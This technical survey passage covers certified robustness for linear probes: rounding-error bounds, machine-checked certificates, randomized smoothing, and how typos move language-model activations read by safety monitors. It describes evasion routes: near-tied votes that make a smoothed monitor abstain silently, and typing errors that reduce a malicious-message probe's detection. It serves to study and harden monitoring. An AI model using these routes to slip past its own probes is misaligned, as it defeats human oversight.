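A larger Lipschitz constant would not help. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the computed network is not a Lipschitz function. Murray instead keeps the real-number constant K and adds a separate limit on the rounding error. If m̂ is the computed margin at the input, the decision is safe when

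m̂ − Kε − E₀ − E > 0.

Here E₀ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E bounds it at every input within distance ε. Both are needed because Kε applies only to real-number margins. The proof uses E₀ to get from the computed margin to the real-number margin at the original input, and E to get from the real-number margin back to the computed one at the perturbed input.

The certifier bounds the rounding error layer by layer. It multiplies the bound from the previous layer by slightly more than the current layer's spectral norm, then adds a bound on the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the activations. It also checks that no number can overflow, because the error formulas don't hold if one does.

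The drawback is that fewer inputs pass. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each model in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences and activation sizes to tighten E₀ and E.

| Model | ε | Ignoring the network's rounding | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
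| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses about one point. The difference comes mostly from the inputs. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while Kε grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the perturbation, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

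The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard radii. Accounting for rounding removed no certificates at 64-bit precision, but at 16-bit precision the method certified no inputs.

### An allowance for one dot product

A probe on given activations needs only the simplest case of this analysis. Let u be the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest representable one. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴. Unless the result overflows or is extremely small, each multiplication or addition returns the true answer times (1 + θ), where θ is between −u and u.

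To compute w·h + b for vectors of length d, the computer rounds each product once and then adds d + 1 numbers. Whatever the order, each product passes through at most d additions. Its contribution to the computed score is therefore the true contribution times at most d + 1 factors of the form (1 + θ). The combined factor differs from 1 by at most

γ = (1 + u)^(d+1) − 1,

which is close to (d + 1)u when that number is small. If A is the sum of the absolute contributions, |w₁h₁| + |w₂h₂| + … + |b|, the computed score differs from the true one by at most γA.

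At a perturbed input, A can grow by at most ε‖w‖* for any of the ℓp norms, so the error there is at most γ(A + ε‖w‖*). Applying Murray's argument, the computed decision cannot flip as long as ε is below

(|ŝ| − 2γA) / ((1 + γ)‖w‖*),

where ŝ is the computed score. This covers every perturbed vector that the number format can represent. The program should evaluate the expression itself with outward rounding or exact fractions.

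For the example probe, A = 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance lowers the ℓ2 radius by about one millionth.

The effect is larger for a wide activation. For example, a probe with 4,096 coordinates whose contributions average 0.01 in absolute value has an A of about 41 if the offset is negligible. Suppose its computed score is 1.5. Of the two 16-bit formats in the table, bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than float16 but keeps only 8 significant bits, compared with 11.

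| Arithmetic | u | γ | Allowance γA | Share of the radius that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 100% |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 | 0.010 | 98.6% |
| float16, adding in pairs | 0.00049 | 0.0069 | 0.28 | 62% |
| float16, any order | 0.00049 | 6.4 | 262 | none |
| bfloat16, any order | 0.0039 | 8.6 million | 350 million | none |

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding reduces the radius by 1.4%, and only scores within about 0.02 of the threshold lose their certificate completely. In pure 16-bit arithmetic, γ exceeds 1, so the formula cannot certify any score. Actual errors are usually far smaller than the allowance because upward and downward roundings partly cancel, but this cancellation is not guaranteed and cannot be assumed in a proof.

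The order of the additions matters a lot at 16 bits. If the computer adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 12 additions before the offset is added. With float16, this recovers 62% of the radius.

Keeping the 16-bit inputs but adding in 32-bit arithmetic, as many accelerators do, is better still. The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so it fits exactly into a float32 number, which has 24. Only the additions then cause rounding errors, and the allowance returns to about 0.010. This assumes that the accelerator's additions are as accurate as standard 32-bit ones. Murray leaves mixed arithmetic for whole networks to future work, but the extension is easy for a single dot product.

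Converting a 32-bit activation to bfloat16 is a separate source of error. It can change each coordinate by up to 0.39%, which could shift this probe's score by 0.16. The change happens before the probe computes its score, so it belongs in the perturbation set, with a separate limit for each coordinate. This error matters if someone computes certificates from 32-bit activations for a model that runs in bfloat16.

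Large cancelling terms can make rounding important even at 32 bits. Newhouse and colleagues' unconstrained language model had an activation of 148,480. If a probe gives such a coordinate a weight of 1 and cancels its usual value with the offset, A is about 297,000 and the allowance is about 73, far more than any ordinary score. This is the linear version of Murray's altered networks, and it can arise unintentionally. A developer who subtracts the average activation before fitting a probe may later fold that subtraction into the offset to save a step. This leaves the real-number score unchanged but can greatly increase the rounding error. Subtracting the average from h before taking the dot product avoids most of the problem.

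For a probe that adds in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding rarely matters unless the score is close to the threshold or A is thousands of times larger than the score. Calculating A for each input to check this takes little computation.

### Machine-checked certificates

A program that computes certificates can contain programming mistakes as well as rounding errors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining neural networks inside Lean, the proof-checking language that Mao and colleagues used for their theorems. The same definition is used to run the network, compute bounds and state what the bounds prove. An outside program can search for a certificate by any method, because Lean recomputes the steps and rejects bounds it cannot reproduce or justify.

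One example is a linear classifier that reads 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified 318 of them at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. Deeper networks were harder to certify. On 30 problems from a set of MNIST networks, the checked methods proved at most 6, while an external version of α-CROWN reported 13.

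TorchLean includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit of the result, including the treatment of infinities and invalid operations. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations match real arithmetic followed by rounding if nothing overflows. They also prove that intervals computed with it contain the true results. But running programs this way is very slow, and one stage of an experiment on neural controllers took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

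Faster checks, including the 30 MNIST checks, use the processor's own floating-point numbers, whose results Lean's core proof checker cannot verify. A user therefore has to trust that the processor, the compiled code and any graphics-processor code follow the expected rules, including the order in which the graphics-processor code adds numbers. George and colleagues state these assumptions. Murray's certifier has a similar gap, since he checked the theory in another proof assistant, Rocq, but wrote the program that issues the certificates in unverified Python.

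Certifying a linear probe requires fewer assumptions than certifying a deep network. The dot-product allowance holds for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to model how the hardware schedules the work. Some processors replace extremely small results with zero, which adds an error of only about 10⁻³⁸ per operation at 32 bits. The certifier still has to establish that each operation is as accurate as the standard requires, and that the weights, offset and threshold in the certificate are the ones used in production.

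## Certificates obtained by sampling, compared with the exact bound

Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote and converts the size of the majority into a certified ℓ2 radius. It does not use the classifier's weights or layers. For a linear probe with two outcomes, smoothing gives the same decision and radius as the exact formula, except that using a finite number of votes makes the radius slightly smaller and leaves a small chance that it is wrong. The formula is therefore the better choice for a probe. Deep networks have no such formula, and smoothing certifies their output on far more large images than deterministic methods do.

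### From votes to a radius

Suppose we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to return for the noisy input. Let p be the probability of that class. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's decision.

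Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so a class that wins 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 0.64. A class that wins barely half the votes has a radius near zero.

We cannot calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and pick the most frequent class.
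2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Use the binomial distribution to compute a lower confidence limit on p. The chance that this limit exceeds the true p is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it in place of p in the formula and report the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The copies in step 2 have to be fresh because the votes that selected the class would overstate its support.

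With more than two classes, most implementations combine all the other classes into one. A more general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), uses the probability q of the runner-up class and can give a larger radius when the remaining votes are split among several classes.

### Why the worst case is a linear classifier

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except the value of p. It is based on the worst case, which is the classifier with this p that loses the most votes when a perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.

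Moving the centre by δ multiplies the probability density of a noisy input z by e^(δ·z/σ² + c), where c does not depend on z. This factor depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, a classifier loses the most votes for its winning class if it assigns that class to the points where the factor is lowest. Those points fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, so the worst case is a linear classifier.

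The rest of the proof is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The half-space has to contain a share p of the noise around x, so its boundary is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂ reduces the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

No larger radius can follow from p alone, because any longer perturbation flips the decision of the half-space classifier, which has the same p.

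The result is also a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore gives any classifier a known Lipschitz bound, including transformers with standard attention, which have no finite Lipschitz constant without it.

### Smoothing a linear probe

For a linear probe, we can calculate p exactly. Noise ε changes the score s by w·ε, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If s is positive, a noisy copy keeps a positive score with probability

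p = Φ(s/(σ‖w‖₂)).

The probability p is above one half whenever s is positive, so the smoothed probe makes the same decision as the original. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = σ · s/(σ‖w‖₂) = s/‖w‖₂. The noise level σ cancels, leaving the closed-form radius. A negative score gives |s|/‖w‖₂ in the same way. The radius is exact because the probe is the worst-case classifier in the proof when δ points from the input straight towards the boundary.

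Nonlinear classifiers can behave very differently, as Cohen and colleagues show with examples on the number line. One such classifier returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of the input 0 fall outside the middle interval, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 with a certified radius of 0.1. Its true radius is infinite, because it returns +1 for every input. Smoothing has also reversed the decision at 0, where the original classifier returns −1.

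Sampling can also certify a smaller radius than the exact one when a linear probe has several classes. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the exact ℓ2 radius is 0.277. At σ = 1, class A gets about 59.9% of the votes, and treating B and C as a single class gives a radius of 0.252. This radius is smaller because the formula assumes that one flat boundary separates A from all the opposing votes, while here there are two boundaries.

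### The cost of a finite sample

The running example has a score of 1.5, ‖w‖₂ = 2.291 and a true radius of 0.655. The table shows the radius that smoothing would certify with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 if the vote count matched its expected value.

| σ | True p | Lower limit on p | Reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99999999997 | 0.99993 | 0.381 |
| 0.25 | 0.9956 | 0.9949 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0.9048 | 0.9019 | 0.646 |
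| 1 | 0.7436 | 0.7394 | 0.641 |

Sampling reduces the radius by only 1% to 2% at the three higher noise levels. The reported radius also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 at σ = 0.25. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the distribution of this radius.

At σ = 0.1, the reported radius is 42% too small. The noise is so weak that all 100,000 copies almost certainly keep the same decision, but a unanimous vote cannot prove that p is 1. It only shows that p is probably at least α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 here. The reported radius therefore cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however robust the classifier is. For α = 0.001, this ceiling rises slowly with the number of samples:

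| Samples | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At σ = 0.1, reporting a radius of 0.64 would take at least 89 billion samples. Raising σ solves this problem for a linear probe because its smoothed decision is the same at every noise level, but for a deep network, more noise can make the base classifier's votes less accurate.

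Even with a well-chosen σ, sampling takes far more computation than the formula. A probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation needs 4,096 multiplications for one score, while 100,000 noisy copies need about 410 million, plus as many random numbers. Adding noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ directly to the score would avoid most of this work, but it requires knowing ‖w‖₂, and with that we can find the exact radius in one division.

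### What each guarantee covers

The closed form gives a deterministic certificate, which is always true in real-number arithmetic. A certificate from smoothing is false with probability at most α for each input. If an operator certifies 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. Their claim that lowering it requires many more samples is too strong. In the running example at σ = 0.5, reducing α to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples lowers the radius only from 0.646 to 0.642. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues also found that α had little effect on certified accuracy. The radius shrinks more near the ceiling, which itself falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Still, no finite number of samples can make the guarantee absolute.

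The certificates also apply to different classifiers. The closed form certifies the operator's existing probe, while smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. An operator who certifies a deep model by smoothing and then deploys the original model without noise has no guarantee for the deployed model. A two-class linear probe always agrees with its smoothed version, so either certificate covers both.

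In deployment, the vote must also rely on a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues use fewer samples for ordinary predictions than for certificates, and their procedure abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, taking 0.15 seconds per prediction, and on 1% with 10,000 samples. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to a point where the certified class still has a majority but the vote is almost tied, so the procedure will often abstain. If a monitor raises no alarm when the procedure abstains, an attacker could evade the monitor without violating its certificate.

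### Limits in other norms

The dual norm gives a linear probe's exact radius for any norm, while sampling with Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius. We can convert an ℓ2 radius to other norms, but this usually loses precision. Any perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most r also has an ℓ2 norm of at most r, so the example's ℓ2 radius of 0.655 is also a sound ℓ1 radius, but the exact ℓ1 radius is 0.75. For ℓ∞, we have to divide the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This gives 0.378, while the exact radius is 0.429. In 4,096 dimensions, the converted radius can be up to 64 times too small.

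Other kinds of noise suit other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives radii for many noise distributions. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, smoothing with uniform noise certified 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 40% for an earlier method based on Laplace noise.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for inputs with a large number of coordinates d, smoothing that uses only the label probabilities cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. This limit holds for any choice of noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 1/√d is about 1/388 of a pixel's range, or less than one of the 255 brightness steps, though the theorem does not fix the constant factor. The closed form avoids this limit because it uses the weights as well as the labels.

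### Why smoothing works better for deep models

Deterministic methods for deep networks are loose, slow or limited to special architectures. Smoothing only requires running the model, so it works even when the weights are secret. Its radius formula is the same for a linear probe and a network with billions of parameters.

A certificate obtained by sampling covers the computation from the point where we add noise to the final decision. Adding noise to the model's input therefore certifies the whole path, including the nonlinear layers. If we add it to the probe's activation instead, the certificate covers only the probe, for which we already have the formula.

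The model must classify noisy inputs consistently, which is difficult because the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. In a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.9. However, the proof depends only on the noise along the direction of the perturbation δ, where its standard deviation is 0.5.

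Most image classifiers perform poorly on images with this noise unless they were trained with it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without noise at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, standard smoothing correctly classified 56.5% of images when the model was trained with noise and 0.4% when it was not.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by removing most of the noise before classification. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that uses a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns to predict the noise in an image. Subtracting the predicted noise in a single step leaves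 an error proportional to the difference between the true and predicted noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images moved further from the originals as the noise level σ increased. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore train the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as damaging as possible, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Results on ImageNet

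In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, taking 110 seconds to certify each one. They certified 37% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3.

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the highest recent figure for ordinary sampling at a radius of 1 is 50.1%, from UCAN, a 2025 method that adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates. Unequal noise naturally certifies an ellipsoid, and the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the coordinate with the least noise. The 50.1% is therefore comparable with the other results only if the radius is that of the ball, not an average over the ellipsoid. An ensemble that averages the scores of several models before each vote reached 39.6% with equal noise in every coordinate. The comparison leaves out denoised smoothing with diffusion models, so neither figure is necessarily the best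 smoothing can achieve.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) includes a direct comparison with LipNeXt, the strongest deterministic method, at the smaller radius of 36/255.

| Method | Type of guarantee | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 (2019) | Probabilistic | 1 | 57% | 37% |
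| Smoothing, ensemble | Probabilistic | 1 | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Smoothing, UCAN (2025) | Probabilistic | 1 | 65.3% | 50.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | Deterministic | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | Probabilistic | 36/255 | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | Deterministic | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Even the 2019 smoothing result at a radius of 1, obtained with ResNet-50, is well above the best deterministic result from 2026, obtained with the far larger LipNeXt. However, smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee and needs thousands of model runs per image, while LipNeXt needs one.

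### Reducing the cost without weakening the guarantee

Many images do not need 100,000 samples if an operator only wants to know whether the radius exceeds a chosen value, because sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. For the example probe at σ = 0.5, about 300 samples would typically be enough to certify a radius of 0.5. Horváth and colleagues sample in stages and divide the allowed failure probability among the stages, so the overall guarantee still holds. This made certification up to 55 times faster on average.

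Another approach is to choose σ separately for each input, to get a larger radius from similar computation. Doing this naively is unsound for a deep network, because a perturbation might change the chosen σ and therefore the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region.

Sun and colleagues use one smoothed model to choose the noise level σ and certify that choice, and another to classify the input at that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The two failure probabilities add up, so limiting each to α/2 preserves the usual guarantee for every input. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, they report improving on earlier methods by 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1 and 9.1% at 1.5.

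### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Laplace-bridged smoothing saves more computation by running the network once instead of thousands of times on noisy copies of the input. Lin and colleagues approximate all the layers below the last one with a linear function around the input, and under this approximation they treat the class scores for noisy inputs as normally distributed. They then replace the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little computation, and they then apply the usual confidence limit and radius formula.

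Certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds, compared with 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, low-cost computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 seconds.

Lin and colleagues describe the method as preserving the formal guarantee, but the confidence limit covers only votes drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and the real network's votes may differ. Their theorem bounds the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces when the variances are sufficiently small, with a constant that depends on the input. It does not bound the error from treating the network as linear. The procedure does not subtract either approximation error from the radius, so its result is an estimate of the radius, not a certificate.

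The paper's own results suggest that the error can be very large. At σ = 0.5, standard smoothing of a model trained without noise found a correct majority for only 0.4% of ImageNet images. Laplace-bridged smoothing, also applied to a model trained without noise, gave 67.0%, and 46.5% at a radius of 1. A radius of 1 at this noise level requires the correct class to win at least 97.7% of the votes. Standard smoothing measures this share accurately with 100,000 votes, and it certified no images at that radius. Unless the two models differed in some other way, most of the radii from Laplace-bridged smoothing do not hold for the real smoothed network.

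### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their method, ProxC, which replaces most certificates with a quick test. The test adds noise to the input once and checks whether the model's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing certificates on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and choose the lowest value at which inputs that failed full certification rarely pass the quick test.

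The guarantee limits false approvals, in which the test approves an input even though a perturbation has changed the model's prediction. On average, the test falsely approves at most 5% of all inputs, whatever perturbations within the radius an attacker chooses. The average is over future inputs, the choice of calibration inputs, and the random noise. The guarantee requires that the unperturbed future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs and that the attacker not know the noise in advance.

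The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs. It does not certify any particular input, so an approved input may be one of the failures. The false-approval rate can exceed 5% for some classes or groups of inputs, and false approvals could also make up more than 5% of the approved inputs.

The threshold has to allow for perturbations, which is calculated with the same formula as in the smoothing proof. A perturbation of size r can raise a false-approval rate q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). At σ = 0.5, keeping the rate under perturbation below 5% requires a rate on unperturbed inputs of at most 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5, and 0.08% for r = 0.75. A few hundred calibration inputs are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method approves nothing at r = 0.75.

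The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The fallback version runs the full certificate only when the quick test rejects an input.

| Method | Inputs approved | Model runs per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | Each input, with high probability |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 51 | Average over inputs |
| ProxC with fallback | 72.4% | 829 | Average over inputs |

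ProxC alone needs one run for the test and 50 for the majority vote that determines the class. Its measured false-approval rate was 2.3%. The fallback version approves slightly more inputs than standard smoothing because it also accepts some that the full certificate would reject.

The saving reduces the share of images certified more for larger perturbations. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC alone approved and correctly classified 28.0% of images, compared with 47.6% for standard smoothing. Using 20,000 samples per input during calibration narrows the gap without adding work at test time. With a vision transformer and a diffusion denoiser, this raised the share of inputs approved at that radius from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for standard smoothing.

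## What a bound on activations guarantees for a language-model probe

All the certificates for a linear probe concern changes to a vector, but people who monitor a language model usually care about changes to text. Connecting the two takes an argument with two premises:

1. The probe's decision stays the same if the activation moves by at most ε.
2. A given change to the text moves the activation by at most ε.

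A probe's decision stays the same under a change to the text if the change moves the activations by at most ε and no perturbation of that size can flip the decision. The closed form proves the second condition for any ε below |s|/‖w‖*, where s is the probe's score and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of its weights. The first condition depends on the language model beneath the probe. Verifiers cannot yet prove it for a full model, so in practice we can only measure how often it holds.

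### Why no norm captures "the same meaning"

Swapping one token for another replaces its entire input vector, so an edit to text can't be made arbitrarily small. A swap can also change the activations of all later tokens, so an edit anywhere in the message can affect a probe that reads only the last token.

Even if we knew how far every edit moved the activation, no value of ε would reliably separate harmless edits from meaningful ones. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this with sentence embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings that kept the meaning and 15 edits that changed it, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name. A panel of three models checked them. With one embedding model, every rewording stayed closer to the original than every meaning-changing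 edit for only 30% of the questions, and with another, for only 20%. A negation may change only a word or two, while a good paraphrase can change most of the sentence. For paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the share rose to between 98% and 100%. This evidence is indirect because it comes from embedding models rather than a chatbot's hidden layers, but many messages to chatbots are as short as those questions.

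The change in score, w·δ, depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found that direction matters for a model's own answers too. When they reworded multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, a large internal shift could leave the answer intact while a smaller one changed it. In Qwen, swapping the direction of part of the shift while keeping its size fixed could change the answer.

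### How far ordinary edits move an activation

David and colleagues measured the effects of typing errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average. The change is usually much smaller for a probe at the end of the message. The table gives their average angles at the end of the message in layer 31 of Llama, converted to distances by assuming that the vector's length stays the same. For comparison, the first row shows the effect of rounding on identical text. Khatri (2026) measured this in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* by changing how many requests the model processed together.

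| Change | Angle | Distance moved, as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in bfloat16, same text | not given | 0.013 |
| Missing space, ten tokens before the probe | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Neighbouring key, ten tokens before the probe | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt | 34.6° | 0.59 |

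Typing a slash instead of a question mark moves the activation about three quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt does. Changing one character can have a larger effect in short messages. When "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of Crance?", the activation turned by 44.2°, but the model still answered "Paris".

These distances limit what any linear probe could certify, however we train it. If two activations lie on opposite sides of the boundary, their ℓ2 radii add up to at most the distance between them. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt are 0.59 vector lengths apart, the average in the table. Their radii then average at most 0.30, so they cannot both be large enough to cover the slash. The average comes from ordinary prompts, so harmful and harmless prompts may typically be further apart.

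### How shifts spread through the model

Small shifts in activations grow little with depth. Khatri found that rounding noise typically grew by a factor of 1.01 per block, and that the noise was about 1.6 times as large in the deeper blocks as in the third. Worst-case Lipschitz bounds allow far more growth, but a typical growth factor cannot replace them in a proof.

The large shifts from typing errors also showed no consistent trend with depth, but they shrank over the tokens that followed. About ten tokens after the error, the angle was less than 15% of its initial size. Two errors together produced up to twice the shift of one alone.

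*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of change to Wikipedia text in GPT-2. Random character changes and typing errors reduced the similarity between the original and altered activations the most, while shuffling nearby tokens reduced it relatively little. Part of this difference is an artefact, because a typing error can split a word into more tokens and shift everything after it, so the comparison no longer compares activations for the same words. Damaging token replacements chosen using the model's gradients disrupted the activations more than random replacements at the same positions, so measurements of random edits do not bound the effect of deliberate ones.

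### What typing errors do to a probe

David and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The probe's input was the layer 31 activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Adding an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors per message, mostly near the end, reduced the share of malicious messages detected from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

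This loss barely shows in the AUC, the probability that a random malicious message scores above a random harmless one, which fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The median change in the probe's output for malicious messages was zero, but for one message in twenty the output fell by at least 0.49. The detection rate of a small nonlinear network reading the same token also fell, by 12.5 percentage points, so the probe's linearity does not explain the loss.

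The most effective repair tested changes the position at which the probe reads the activation. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, where the effect of a typing error has mostly faded, and removes the text before the model replies. A probe trained at this position detected 99.3% of malicious messages without typing errors and 98.7% of those with them, a loss of 0.6 percentage points. Training the original probe on messages with random typing errors left a loss of 3.7 points.

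Moving the readout reduces the distance the activation moves, but the new position requires a new probe, so an operator has to recalculate the certified radii there. Retraining the probe instead changes its weights and therefore the radii.

The new position's advantage was less clear when David and colleagues tested the probes on datasets left out of training. Without typing errors, the original probe detected 38.9% of malicious messages and the probe at the new position detected 47.2%. Typing errors lowered these rates by 3.5 and 4.5 points respectively, so the new position still gave better detection but not greater stability.

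Besides pushing activations across a fixed boundary, rewording can cause a deeper problem by making true and false statements harder to separate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and retrained them whenever they altered the statements. On simple statements in their original form, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Typing errors, unusual word order and translation made separation worse, even though the probes had trained on the altered text. The same happened across four model families. Choosing better weights would therefore not fully solve the problem.

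*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a larger drop for a probe that was not retrained. Across five models, its AUC for detecting dishonest answers fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the amount of rewording does not seem to explain the drop. Part of it may come from the questions being new to the probe.

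### Using the bound with measured shifts

The closed form is still useful if we replace the second premise with a measurement. We choose a class of edits, such as one random typing error per message, and apply it to a sample of past messages. We then run the model on each message before and after the edit and record ‖δ‖. We take a high quantile of these distances as ε and compare it with the certified radius of each new message.

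Suppose an operator measures how far one random typing error shifts the activations in each of 999 messages, and the 990th smallest shift has an ℓ2 norm of 7.2. If future messages and errors come from the same distribution, a new shift exceeds 7.2 with probability at most 1%. The probe's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so a message with a score of 4 has a radius of 4/0.5 = 8. This is more than 7.2, so the operator marks the decision as stable. A message with a score of 3 has a radius of 6, which is less than 7.2, so its decision stays unmarked.

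The result is an empirical rate, not a proof about either message. On average, at most 1% of all messages will both be marked "stable" and change sides after a random typing error. As with ProxC, the failure rate among marked messages can be higher. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of edits or errors chosen deliberately.

For a single fixed probe, measuring the change in score directly is less conservative. Suppose the 990th smallest value of |w·δ| in the same sample is 0.9. Any score further than 0.9 from the threshold then gets the same statistical guarantee, whereas the norm requires a distance of 7.2 × 0.5 = 3.6. *Safety Game* (2025) suggests a similar approach for a model's safety scores, with an error limit based on a high quantile of their variation under rewording. The advantage of the norm is that the operator can reuse the value 7.2 for any linear probe on that activation,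 including one trained later.

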